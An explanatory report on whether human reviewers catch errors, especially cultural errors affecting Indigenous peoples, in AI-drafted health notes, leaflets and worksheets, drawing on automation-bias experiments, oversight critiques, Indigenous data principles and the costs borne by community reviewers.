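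New Zealand's rules on consent are now stricter than the practice reported in the Otago survey. The Medical Council requires informed consent before a doctor uses an AI scribe to record a consultation, and the College of Midwives wants midwives to obtain it for every consultation and offer an alternative. Consent lets patients refuse the recording but gives them no say in the notes, because none of these rules requires the clinician to show them the draft. New Zealanders have a legal right to see their health records and ask for corrections, but other staff may have relied on the notes before a patient does so. Reading a sensitive passage back to the patient would take a minute or so and would let the person cultural safety is meant to protect judge the wording.

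### Why institutions choose human review

Institutions want human review mainly because it keeps a person accountable. As the Medical Council points out, a doctor's registration can't transfer to an AI system. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a note, and a regulator can discipline the doctor for a careless one.

*Maintaining patient trust as artificial intelligence's role in healthcare grows* (Dobson, Stowell and Whittaker, 2026) drew on interviews with 63 New Zealand health service users and professionals, about a fifth of them Māori. Participants did not want AI to override human expertise and knowledge of the patient's circumstances. They also wanted Māori to be represented in developing AI tools and governing their use. A check by whichever clinician is on duty addresses the first concern but does not provide that representation. The interviews used hypothetical scenarios and ended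 in February 2024, so they don't show what people think after encountering an AI scribe in an emergency department.

A hospital can also tell staff to check an AI tool's drafts from the day it installs the tool, whereas the EU has postponed its oversight rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, partly because the standards weren't ready. This speed matters in Australia, where most AI scribes don't count as medical devices and the medicines regulator doesn't assess them, so review by practitioners is often the only check on the notes.

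Finally, anyone can read a draft and change a sentence without access to the model. A clinic can't inspect a company's training text or retrain its software, and Health New Zealand warns that users can't see how a model produces its output. Human review also continues to work after the company updates the model, when an earlier test of the software may be out of date.

Institutions with enough staff can do more than require human review. *HealthX building a governed AI Foundation Service* (McBeth, 2026) reported in September that Health New Zealand is building a service that will let approved projects use selected models in a controlled environment. A small clinic doesn't have the staff for this, so its practical alternative to human review is to stop using AI. It can name a responsible person and start checking outputs right away, but that person may not be able to recognise a cultural error.

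## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human review protects people only if the reviewer notices the errors in a draft. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that people are not always effective or consistent at reviewing AI-generated text. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors in AI output and recorded how often doctors accepted them. The errors were all medical, so the results are only indirect evidence about cultural errors.

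### Six cases, three with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to look at a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

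According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence they gave for and against each one, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. Accuracy on the top diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the whole loss came from the other three, where it was about twice the overall average. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the group assigned flawed recommendations may never have seen an error.

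The raw gap between the two averages is 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues report an adjusted gap of 14.0. An adjusted gap estimates what the difference would have been if the groups had been alike in other ways, such as the doctors' experience. Random assignment makes groups alike in the long run, but with only 22 doctors in each, one group can easily end up stronger. Suppose the doctors who got flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others if everyone had received the same advice. Their ability would then have hidden part of the harm, and the true loss would be 11.6 + 2.4 = 14.0 points. Adjustment also widened the gap for the top diagnosis, from 14.4 points to 18.3. The public part of the registration omits the analysis plan, so it doesn't show which differences the researchers adjusted for. The raw and adjusted gaps are both well above the 8 points they designed the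 trial to detect.

### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation?

Wrong information from any source might have had the same effect. A doctor might also follow a confident but mistaken referral letter, and that wouldn't be automation bias. The trial can't rule this out, because all the advice in both groups came from ChatGPT.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong text under two labels, telling some that ChatGPT wrote it and others that a senior colleague did. They would also need a correct version under each label. Then:

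automation effect = accuracy lost to wrong advice labelled "ChatGPT" − accuracy lost to the same advice labelled "colleague"

If doctors lost 14 points whether the advice was labeled as coming from ChatGPT or from a colleague, the automation effect would be zero. If they lost 14 points under the ChatGPT label and 6 under the colleague label, 8 of the 14 points would be due to their trust in the machine.

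A group given no advice would also be useful. The doctors who scored 84.9% had good advice, so the gap reflects both the harm of bad advice and the benefit of good advice. If doctors without advice had scored 75%, the planted errors would have done little harm beyond depriving doctors of good advice.

A midwife may approve a bad leaflet because she trusts the software or because she believes what she reads. The risk to the clinic is much the same either way, but the remedy differs. If people tend to believe any confidently written text, telling staff to be wary of AI will not help much, and leaflets written by colleagues need the same check.

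*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that suggests how large the effect can be. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This study didn't include suggestions from a colleague either. *Augmentation or erosion* also suggests that fluent text might make people even more trusting, which is plausible, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

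### Editing a draft without fixing it

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which twenty American primary care doctors read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply that they could edit before "sending" it. This task is closer to checking a draft than diagnosing a patient with optional advice is. Four of the replies contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty replies, and only one doctor fixed all four.

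Epocrates reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, or seven to nine doctors out of 20. But 13 to 15 doctors failed to fix each error, so at least four doctors per draft must have changed something and left the error in. A hospital that judged its reviewers by how often they edited drafts would overlook these failures.

Nine in ten of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, and three-quarters called them safe to use. Their trust was usually justified, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. A reviewer who has just approved several good drafts may well skim the next one. The study had no group of doctors writing their own replies, so it doesn't show whether patients would have been better off without the AI.

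Doctors in real clinics may rely on AI less than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA with real patients. The researchers trained a program to identify, from doctors' notes alone, which consultations had involved PreA. It did little better than chance, so the doctors had evidently not copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the researchers hadn't planted errors in those assessments, so the trial doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a bad one.

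Reviewers can also reject correct output. Medical Economics describes an essay on research into teams of people and AI, which found that adding a human check lowered performance on tasks where AI did better alone. One reason is that people, especially highly trained experts, often override software even after hearing that it is more accurate. This is a weak argument against reviewing cultural content, since models do poorly there, but overriding correct output could still do cultural harm. For example, if a model did mention that families may take the placenta home, a midwife who had never heard of the practice might delete the line as a mistake.

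### Warning lights

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test of one remedy by the Lahore team behind the six-case trial. The team gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

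Three models from different companies supplied the ratings. According to the registered design, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, each model rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy was 85% and the ratings were 90%, 80% and 70%, the average of 80% would turn the light red.

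Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be barely noticeable or nearly as large as the 14-point loss in the earlier trial. The second trial used a newer model and had no group with error-free advice, so it doesn't show how much of that loss the warnings undid. It also doesn't show which warning helped, because the doctors saw both together.

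The coloured light works only if other models detect the error. In this trial, the researchers wrote the errors. Models may detect such errors more easily than ones they would make themselves, which include many cultural errors. The models in the survey studies were mostly biased in the same direction, and Gemini scored invented accounts of Igbo culture much higher than the Igbo linguist did. Three models could easily all give high confidence to the claim that hospital staff dispose of the placenta after a birth. The midwife would then see a green light, which might make her less careful than if there were no light.

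Showing reviewers explanations for the software's predictions may not help either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased imaging system. Their accuracy fell to 61.7%. When the system also displayed explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

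### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who researches governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and identifies two flaws. First, the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests they can't. Training is the usual answer, but the first Lahore trial shows its limits, since the doctors had just taken 20 hours of it.

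The second flaw follows from the first. Officials who believe that a person will catch the mistakes may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected. When critics point out its faults, the agency can reply that a human makes the final decision. When someone gets hurt, that person is blamed, despite probably having had no say in buying the system, while the vendor and the managers who chose it avoid responsibility. Health New Zealand's guidance partly shares this flaw, since it makes a nurse fully responsible for a machine translation into a language she may not read.

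Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The best answer to Green is that people catch errors when they have good information of their own. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined an American child-welfare hotline where staff use a risk score from software to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some scores. The staff couldn't see the correct ones, but they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. They were more likely to override a score when it was badly wrong, and they still chose to investigate about 30% of the reports with the lowest scores.

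The staff often investigated when a score was too low, but they showed much less sign of correcting scores that were too high, except in the highest-risk group. They were therefore more likely to attend to a child the software had overlooked than to leave a wrongly suspected family alone. This matters for Indigenous families in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, whom child-welfare agencies already investigate more often than other families.

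*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers must be able to change the outcome, know when something is wrong and what to do about it, be capable of carrying out that action, and want to prevent the harm. The midwife with the leaflet meets most of these. She can delete the sentence about the placenta and would be glad to, although she may be tired or short of time. But she may not know that anything is wrong, and neither a warning about automation bias nor an extra ten minutes would give her that knowledge.

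The four conditions are a better answer to Green's first point than to his second. They show that oversight can work, but a clinic that never tests whether its staff meet them can still cite them to excuse buying a poor system. The conditions are compatible with Green's demand for evidence in advance, and they indicate what that evidence should cover.

### Reviewers with different knowledge

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives the same texts to people who know a community and people who don't, then compares the cultural errors each group catches. Bhagat and colleagues had people mark errors in stories about their own parts of India, but had no outsiders read the same stories. We therefore can't tell from their study how many outsiders would notice an error such as chicken tikka being sold near the Golden Temple in Amritsar.

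The closest study is Google's *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024). Doctors and health equity specialists rated answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, for six kinds of bias, including stereotypes, the exclusion of some people's experiences, and the omission of social causes of ill health. The table shows how often each group reported bias.

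| Questions | Doctors | Health equity experts |
|---|---|---|
| 240 questions, some ordinary and some intended to provoke bias | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| Seven sets intended to provoke bias | 14.1% | 12.6% |

In the first row, the experts reported bias almost three times as often as the doctors, but in the second the two groups hardly differed. The experts found more inaccuracy and exclusion than the doctors in one of the seven sets, which focused on health disparities in the United States. This fits the idea that knowledge helps people see what is missing, but the results overall are too uneven to prove it.

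Members of the public also rated answers to the 240 questions, and they reported bias more often than either group of professionals. Younger people reported more than older people, and Black participants more than white participants. The public may have noticed bias that the professionals missed, or may have raised more false alarms. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it had no agreed list of biased answers.

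One answer contained a known falsehood, that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness. Only one of the five doctors and one of the five equity experts flagged it, so both groups would have passed it by majority vote. All the raters had instructions to look for bias, so a nurse checking a leaflet between patients might catch even less.

None of this concerned Indigenous peoples. Pfohl and colleagues note that their experts may not have had the right expertise for every identity and setting. A reviewer who knows a great deal about unequal treatment in American hospitals may know nothing about Māori births, so a general qualification in equity does not show that a reviewer can judge a text about a particular people.

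### Why omissions and familiar framings are hard to see

In an invented case, a teacher in an Australian country town asks a model for a local history worksheet. The worksheet begins, "Settlers founded the town in 1826 on unused land, and it soon became a centre of the wool trade." The teacher finds the correct year, 1862, on the council's website and fixes the date.

The website also says the land was unused, so the same check that corrected the date appears to confirm the framing. A wrong fact conflicts with something a reviewer knows or can look up, but a dominant framing agrees with both, because the model learned from histories like the ones the teacher was taught and the website relied on. She may not even see "unused land" as a claim that needs checking.

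The worksheet also leaves out the Aboriginal people who were living there when the settlers arrived. The teacher could find their name and what happened to them in a few minutes, but nothing on the worksheet prompts her to look. She may also feel that she has checked it properly because she caught the wrong date.

In the study of doctors' replies to patients, omissions can't have been much harder to catch than factual errors. The four faulty replies included both, and between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix each one. But the doctors had the training to know what a safe reply should contain, whereas the teacher has no comparable training in the history of the people whom the worksheet leaves out.

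Models may also write about a group much as an outsider would. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) collected people's descriptions of their own group and outsiders' attempts to write as members of it, then compared both with text from GPT-4 in the same role. For many groups, GPT-4's text was closer to the outsiders' imitations. A likely reason is that outsiders write much of the online text about a group. The pattern was common for groups including white men, women and people with impaired vision, so applying it to Indigenous peoples is an inference. But outsiders have also written a large share of what is online about many Indigenous peoples. A reviewer from outside the group has little reason to question a draft that sounds like something they might have written.

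A framing can even affect how people interpret evidence that contradicts it. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI labelled fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The drug worked equally well in both groups. Doctors who saw the results still judged it more effective for the patients labelled "highly sensitive", and they made the same mistake in a second experiment, where the drug didn't work at all. Members of the public had done about as badly in an earlier study. The labels were medical, but a phrase in a patient's notes could have the same effect. If an AI scribe describes a Māori family as "reluctant to engage", the next nurse may interpret an ordinary silence as proof of reluctance.

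### What remains in 1,000 documents

Suppose a health service uses a model to draft 1,000 documents, and 100 of them contain one cultural error each. These numbers are invented because no one has measured the real rate. One person reviews every document and correctly fixes each error they notice. If they notice 30% of the errors, 70 remain, compared with 20 if they notice 80%.

The lower rate is close to that of the doctors in Biro's study, who fixed one-third of the faulty replies when looking for errors in their own field. No study supports the higher rate for cultural errors, so it is an optimistic case.

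The service might add a second reviewer. If each reviewer's chance of noticing an error doesn't depend on whether the other noticed it, then:

errors remaining = 100 × (1 − detection rate)²

If both reviewers miss the same things, the second one finds nothing new.

| Detection rate of each reviewer | One reviewer | Two reviewers who miss errors independently | Two reviewers who miss the same errors |
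|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 remain | 49 remain | 70 remain |
| 80% | 20 remain | 4 remain | 20 remain |

Two midwives with the same training and background are likely to fall somewhere between the last two columns. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are invisible to anyone without knowledge of the community, and each midwife has a 75% chance of catching each of the other 40. On average, each midwife then finds 30 errors, and adding the second reduces the number remaining from 70 to 62.5. Ten more midwives like them would reduce it to about 60. If the first midwife instead worked with one reviewer from the community, who caught half of the 60 invisible errors and none of the others, 40 would remain.

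The service can't see any of this from its own records. It knows only that its reviewers fixed 30 errors in 1,000 documents, which looks like an error rate of 3%. Comparing two reviewers' lists can make the picture worse. A standard way to estimate the total, which ecologists also use to count animals, is:

estimated total = errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both

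If each reviewer independently finds 30 errors, they should have about nine in common, and the estimate is 30 × 30 ÷ 9 = 100, which is correct. If they miss the same errors, they find the same 30, and the estimate is 30 × 30 ÷ 30 = 30. The manager would conclude that the reviewers had found every error, although 70 remained in the documents.

Planting known errors among the ordinary drafts, as the medical researchers did, would give a more accurate figure. But staff can't plant an error they don't recognise as one, so people from the community would have to write the test.

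## Who should judge whether an output is culturally safe?

Under cultural safety, the people who receive a service decide whether it is safe for them. A midwife from outside the community can check a leaflet's facts and predict which lines will upset people. But if she certifies the leaflet as culturally safe, she is making a decision that belongs to the families it is for.

More knowledge would improve her predictions but would not entitle her to give that verdict. An anthropologist who has studied Māori births for decades may know more about burying the placenta than a young Māori mother does. But the anthropologist lacks standing, because the community has not recognised them as entitled to judge and can't replace them if they judge badly. Shedlock, one of several Māori people quoted in an article by the New Zealand news site The Spinoff, says that anyone may learn, but that knowledge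 changes its meaning when it isn't "underwritten by someone in the community".

Reviewers with standing in their community can be wrong too. A respected Māori midwife might approve a leaflet containing a line that some Māori families dislike, so a community's approval should never stop a family from objecting.

### The Hawaiʻi workshops

Public schools in Hawaiʻi have had to teach Hawaiian language and culture since 1987, and many of their teachers now use AI. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, asked 22 public school educators what would help them check AI output. They held four one-hour workshops in March 2025 at two elementary schools on Oʻahu, one of which offers a programme taught in Hawaiian. Fifteen had used AI in their teaching, and about 40% had used it for tasks involving Hawaiian culture, such as translation. Half had come across biased output.

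The researchers showed each group some real outputs. When asked about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi, ChatGPT wrote that Hawaiians welcomed him at first, that tensions grew, and that his visit "ended tragically" with his death in 1779. It didn't mention that Cook had tried to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu, the ruling chief of the island of Hawaiʻi, or that his crew brought venereal diseases and tuberculosis, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. A teacher who checked the date and place of Cook's death would find no mistake, but pupils would not learn about the attempted kidnapping.

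The educators described five kinds of fault: wrong facts, shallow references to Hawaiian culture, Western accounts of history, too little diversity, and a tendency to treat Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past. One educator had asked ChatGPT to organise the year's *moʻolelo* (traditional stories), and it confused a story about Maui finding the islands with one about Maui and the sun. Another group looked at AI-generated pictures of a "modern classroom in Hawaiʻi" and said they looked like pictures from the 1980s.

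The groups then designed tools for checking AI output, and three ideas kept coming up.

One tool would trace the genealogy of a source, showing who wrote it, who taught the writer, and who taught that teacher. Proverbs and *moʻolelo* vary with the person who interprets them, so there is often no single correct version to compare an output with. "You're always going back to who was their teacher?" one participant said. An ordinary citation doesn't list the writer's teachers. The tool would be hard to build because models can't reliably identify the sources of what they write and many of the relevant sources aren't online. Someone would also have to maintain a collection of trusted sources and decide who could add to it.

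A second tool would show whether an answer gave Western or Native Hawaiian accounts of events, and which viewpoints it left out. However, any answer leaves out an unlimited number of things. Zhao and colleagues suggest that users could name a viewpoint and have the software look for it, but this helps only users who already know what should be there.

The third would flag problematic passages with a bright warning. Teachers wanted it partly for their pupils, who could mark a passage themselves and name the type of bias they saw.

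Zhao and colleagues combined these ideas in a design for a browser extension. A teacher who was unsure about a passage could search earlier reports of similar problems or flag it for a more experienced member of the community. The reports would stay on local computers, partly because some teachers in the Hawaiian-language programme feared that people hostile to Hawaiians would misuse anything they put online.

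The researchers set out to design a general-purpose tool but concluded that it would oversimplify the knowledge it was supposed to protect. They argue that auditing should be a community process, in which people with different kinds of knowledge share the work and the community shapes the tools it uses. They also argue that the results should help the community directly. Participants wanted to know whether a lesson plan suited their class, or whether to use AI for it at all, and rarely talked about improving the AI companies' products.

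The study shows what these teachers wanted, but it produced sketches rather than a working program, so it doesn't show that the tools would work. The participants were volunteers from two schools on one island, and teachers who opposed AI may have stayed away. Two of the nine researchers were of Native Hawaiian descent, but the two who ran the workshops were outsiders. The researchers recruited educators, not elders or cultural practitioners, so the study's "community" was a school community that included people who had recently moved to Hawaiʻi.

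### Disagreement, plain facts and volume

One objection to community review is that communities disagree. The workshop materials included a maths puzzle about children picking pineapples. Most participants found it offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, but some in one workshop said they "don't see it being biased". The workshops also disagreed on who should govern a checking tool. One favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide.

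These disagreements are a good reason to consult several people, but not to let outsiders decide. Doctors also disagree about diagnoses, and hospitals still leave those decisions to doctors. Zhao and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their reasons and see how others judged similar cases. Sometimes the text can leave the choice open, as a leaflet does when it asks parents what they would like to do with the placenta.

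Reviewers need to separate disputes about what is offensive from disputes about what happened, because a worksheet about Cook has to include definite claims. Cook's attempt to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu, for example, is a historical event rather than a Hawaiian opinion about Cook. Zhao and colleagues warn that presenting a suppressed history as one more "perspective" can make it seem less serious.

It can be hard to say which community should judge an output. *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026) reports that Rāhera Turner, who chairs a Māori Deaf-led advisory group, says AI-generated signs look unnatural and lack the *wairua* (spirit) of people signing. A hearing Māori reviewer could approve the script of a health video and not notice that its signs were wrong. A Deaf reviewer who wasn't Māori might notice the signs but miss cultural problems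 in the script.

Another objection is that some outputs only need a factual check. This is true of a list of clinic hours, but it isn't always obvious which outputs are like that. In the pineapple puzzle, Malia picks four more pineapples than Leilani, Leilani picks twice as many as Kai, and together they pick 28. If Kai picks x:

x + 2x + (2x + 4) = 28, so x = 4.8

Any maths teacher who works out the answer will notice that Kai can't have picked 4.8 pineapples. Changing the total to 29 fixes the sum, and the teacher may then think the puzzle is ready for the class, even though the correction doesn't address any cultural problem with the pineapples.

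Finally, nobody can review everything, since a single teacher may generate dozens of worksheets in a term, and a hospital thousands of notes. Under the argument from cultural safety, institutions must choose carefully which texts to show to people with the standing to judge them, and must not describe a text as culturally safe if no such person has judged it, but a community doesn't have to read every text.

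### Why review comes too late for consent

Review starts only after a company has trained the model and the model has produced a draft. Two sets of principles cover the earlier decisions about data.

OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) is a set of principles from First Nations in Canada. Suppose a university holds recordings of a First Nation's elders telling stories. Under OCAP, the nation collectively owns the information in them and controls who may use it and for what. Its members must be able to access the recordings wherever the university keeps them. Possession means the nation physically holds the data, or chooses who does, which makes its other rights easier to enforce. University of Toronto Libraries' *The First Nations Principles of Ownership, Control, Access, and Possession (OCAP®)* describes a commitment to OCAP as recognition of inherent rights, "not as a procedural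 checklist".

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles in 2019. They complement the FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, and which don't address who benefits or who might object. University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* defines the four parts of CARE roughly as follows:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should benefit from the systems that hold and use the data.
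- Authority to control: others must recognise Indigenous peoples' rights in the data and respect their authority over it.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data must share how its use supports self-determination and collective benefit.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should be the main concern at every stage, from collection to reuse.

According to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), OCAP came first and informed CARE. Where a community has its own rules, those take priority, and CARE serves as a minimum standard.

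Both sets of principles fit the standard of free, prior and informed consent. A community must be able to say no without pressure, must decide before the use begins, and must know what it is agreeing to. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, applies this standard to data and AI. *EMRIP19* (2026), by the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus, adds that clicking a box can't provide such consent, because the knowledge is collective and communities have their own laws and procedures for deciding about it.

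*Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, including 1,381 hours of Māori speech (about 0.2%). Te Hiku Media's Papa Reo project asked where the data came from and who gave OpenAI the right to build on it (quoted by the blogger Willison, 2023). Reviewing Whisper's transcripts can't answer those questions, even if the transcripts are perfect.

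A remedy would have to involve the training itself, which clinicians who check Whisper's transcripts cannot change. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed working with Māori to clarify how others may use their data, then retraining and re-releasing Whisper without the Māori recordings. The request concerned an English-only version of Whisper, and a reply pointed to the multilingual versions instead.

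A people could agree to the continued use of its data, perhaps in return for payment or a share in decisions. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance says that CARE covers data others have already collected, which allows for such an agreement. But the people's representatives would have to negotiate it with the developer, and a reviewer who approves a leaflet has not given consent on the people's behalf.

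Developers might reply that they used material anyone could find online. New Zealand's sign language board rejects this argument in the statement that Dalton-Reedy quotes: "Public visibility does not mean people have consented". But the developers' argument is stronger for some material than for other material. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples defines Indigenous data as any information that is from Indigenous peoples, about them or likely to affect them. This would include a journalist's report on a tribal council's finances, and if using the report required the council's consent, the council could suppress criticism of itself. The case for consent is strongest for what a people created, such as recordings and stories. Even then, a speaker may want to share her own recordings when her community doesn't, and neither CARE nor OCAP makes that conflict easy to resolve.

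### What reviewing costs the reviewers

Shani Gwin, a Métis entrepreneur in Edmonton, used to work in government communications, where she was one of the few Indigenous people on her team. According to the Calgary Journal (2026), colleagues often gave her Indigenous content to check for misinformation. She told Edify (2025), a local magazine, that people still text her as their "one Indigenous friend" when they want her to judge an awkward remark.

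Requests like these can easily become unpaid work on top of a person's job. Counting unpaid work would more than double Māori women's measured contribution to New Zealand's economy, according to figures cited by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Many of these women also have tribal responsibilities. If a hospital asks its one Māori midwife to read every AI draft, she has less time for her patients or her family. The UN report also describes "research fatigue" among Inuit in Greenland, who have contributed to study after study without seeing much improvement in their communities. AI companies and institutions could cause the same fatigue by repeatedly asking people to review drafts.

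The work can also be unpleasant, because someone who tests a model for insults has to read them. Reviewers from the group under attack may have heard the same insults elsewhere. MIT Solve's *wâsikan kisewâtisiwin* states that more than half of Indigenous people aged 16 to 30 in Canada are targets of online hate speech. That figure does not measure distress among people who review AI output, but the risk is reason enough to let them limit what they read and stop when they want to.

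Reviewers may be most discouraged by how little their work changes. A reviewer can delete the sentence about staff disposing of the placenta, but the model may write it again next week. Zhao and colleagues point out that most audits aim to improve the model, which leaves the company free to ignore the findings. Yet if a bad leaflet passes review, the clinic can say that a Māori colleague approved it. Green's warning about people who take the blame for systems they didn't choose applies especially to these reviewers.

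Paying reviewers would address only part of this problem. Zhao and colleagues gave each participant a $40 gift card for an hour's workshop, so paying people for such work is feasible. But a paid reviewer may still have no power over the model, and a reviewer whose income depends on the clinic may hesitate to tell the clinic to stop using AI.

Gwin built a tool, *wâsikan kisewâtisiwin* ("kind electricity" in Cree), to do some of the correcting. It scans documents for colonial framing, bias and historical errors, and suggests changes. iPhone in Canada's *Telus Becomes First Beta Tester for New Indigenous AI Writing Tool* (2026) reports that thousands of employees at Telus, a Canadian telephone company, are using it and helping to improve its accuracy. The tool could spare people from explaining the same basic points repeatedly. The article gives no error rate, though, and a document that passes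 the software has not had community review.

### Four positions

The simplest arrangement is to let any trained professional review outputs. Clinics already employ such people, regulators can hold them to account, and nobody has to ask an Indigenous colleague to speak for an entire people. It also keeps non-Indigenous staff responsible for examining their own assumptions, as cultural safety requires. But professionals may lack the cultural knowledge to spot errors. In the Hawaiʻi workshops, teachers in one group had never heard of the *ʻohe kāpala*, a bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they couldn't have known that an AI-generated picture of one was wrong. A Native Hawaiian participant in another group thought that many teachers new to Hawaiʻi would use such a picture "without thinking twice". Training could teach these teachers about the stamp, but it wouldn't give them the standing to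 judge on behalf of Native Hawaiians whether an output is culturally safe.

Paid community reviewers bring knowledge and standing, and a clinic could introduce this kind of review within weeks, without waiting for companies to change their models. But the clinic still chooses the texts, the deadline and often the reviewers, and it may present their approval of one leaflet as the community's approval of the whole system. Reviewers therefore need the power to reject a draft, and the community should have a say in choosing them.

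Supporters of community control want decisions to start much earlier, with the data and the purpose of the system. Victoria Pruden, president of the Métis National Council, writes in Policy Options (2026) that "Métis must co-develop the rules". *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) proposes making CARE and OCAP legally binding and requiring companies to design systems with communities before deploying them. In Khan and colleagues' review of AI in Indigenous health, 15 of the 18 publications stressed Indigenous involvement at the design stage. Many of these are ethical or policy documents, so the count shows wide agreement on the principle but does not prove that the resulting tools are better.

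Control can address consent, which no kind of review can. Gwin's company has an Elders Circle drawn from several First Nations, Métis and Inuit peoples, and it seeks permission for its data instead of scraping it. The elders recommended a ceremony to ask the ancestors for direction, and Gwin told Edify that the company then went ahead "very slowly and with elders". In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the technologist Amber Craig describes plans to bring data about her people's land and water home and store it on that land. This takes money, time and skilled people, and the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus notes that many communities in Asia don't have reliable internet. Whoever runs the system also has to deal with internal disagreement, and someone still has to catch the mistakes that even a community's own model can make.

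The fourth position is to refuse AI for some material, however good the model or the reviewer. Pruden describes Métis knowledge as sacred and often oral, with responsibilities that AI systems can't respect. Some harm comes from disclosure itself. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples warns that digitising information about sacred sites could lead outsiders to desecrate them, and correcting the description would only make the sites easier to find. Gwin's tool likewise withholds traditional teachings. A community's consent is also meaningful only if it can refuse.

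Refusal can leave a model relying on outsiders' accounts and deprive people of tools they would like to use. In the International Land Coalition's *A message from the Co-Chairs*, Indigenous representatives reject the idea that their peoples oppose modernity, and say that AI could help revive languages if communities own the data and consent to its use. It also matters who refuses. A university that bans AI for all work on Indigenous subjects may protect sacred knowledge, but it makes the decision for the people concerned, including any who would have said yes.

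Each of these positions suits some texts better than others, so they conflict less than they seem to. An elder doesn't need to review a parking notice, but professional training, however extensive, doesn't entitle a nurse to publish a description of a ceremony.

### A possible triage

A clinic or school could sort its AI tasks by what the text is about and whom it affects. This sketch gives the decision to a different person in each case:

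| Kind of text | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Routine text unrelated to anyone's customs, history or identity | A parking notice | Any trained member of staff, with a random sample going to community reviewers |
| A record about one person | An AI scribe's note | The clinician checks the facts, and the patient judges the wording |
| Text for or about a people | A leaflet on birth, a worksheet on Cook | Staff check the facts, then two paid community reviewers approve or reject it |
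| Text in an Indigenous language | A translated leaflet | A fluent speaker of the community's own variety, in addition to the reviewers above |
| Restricted or sacred knowledge | A ceremony, a story that belongs to a family | Those who hold the knowledge, before anyone uses AI |

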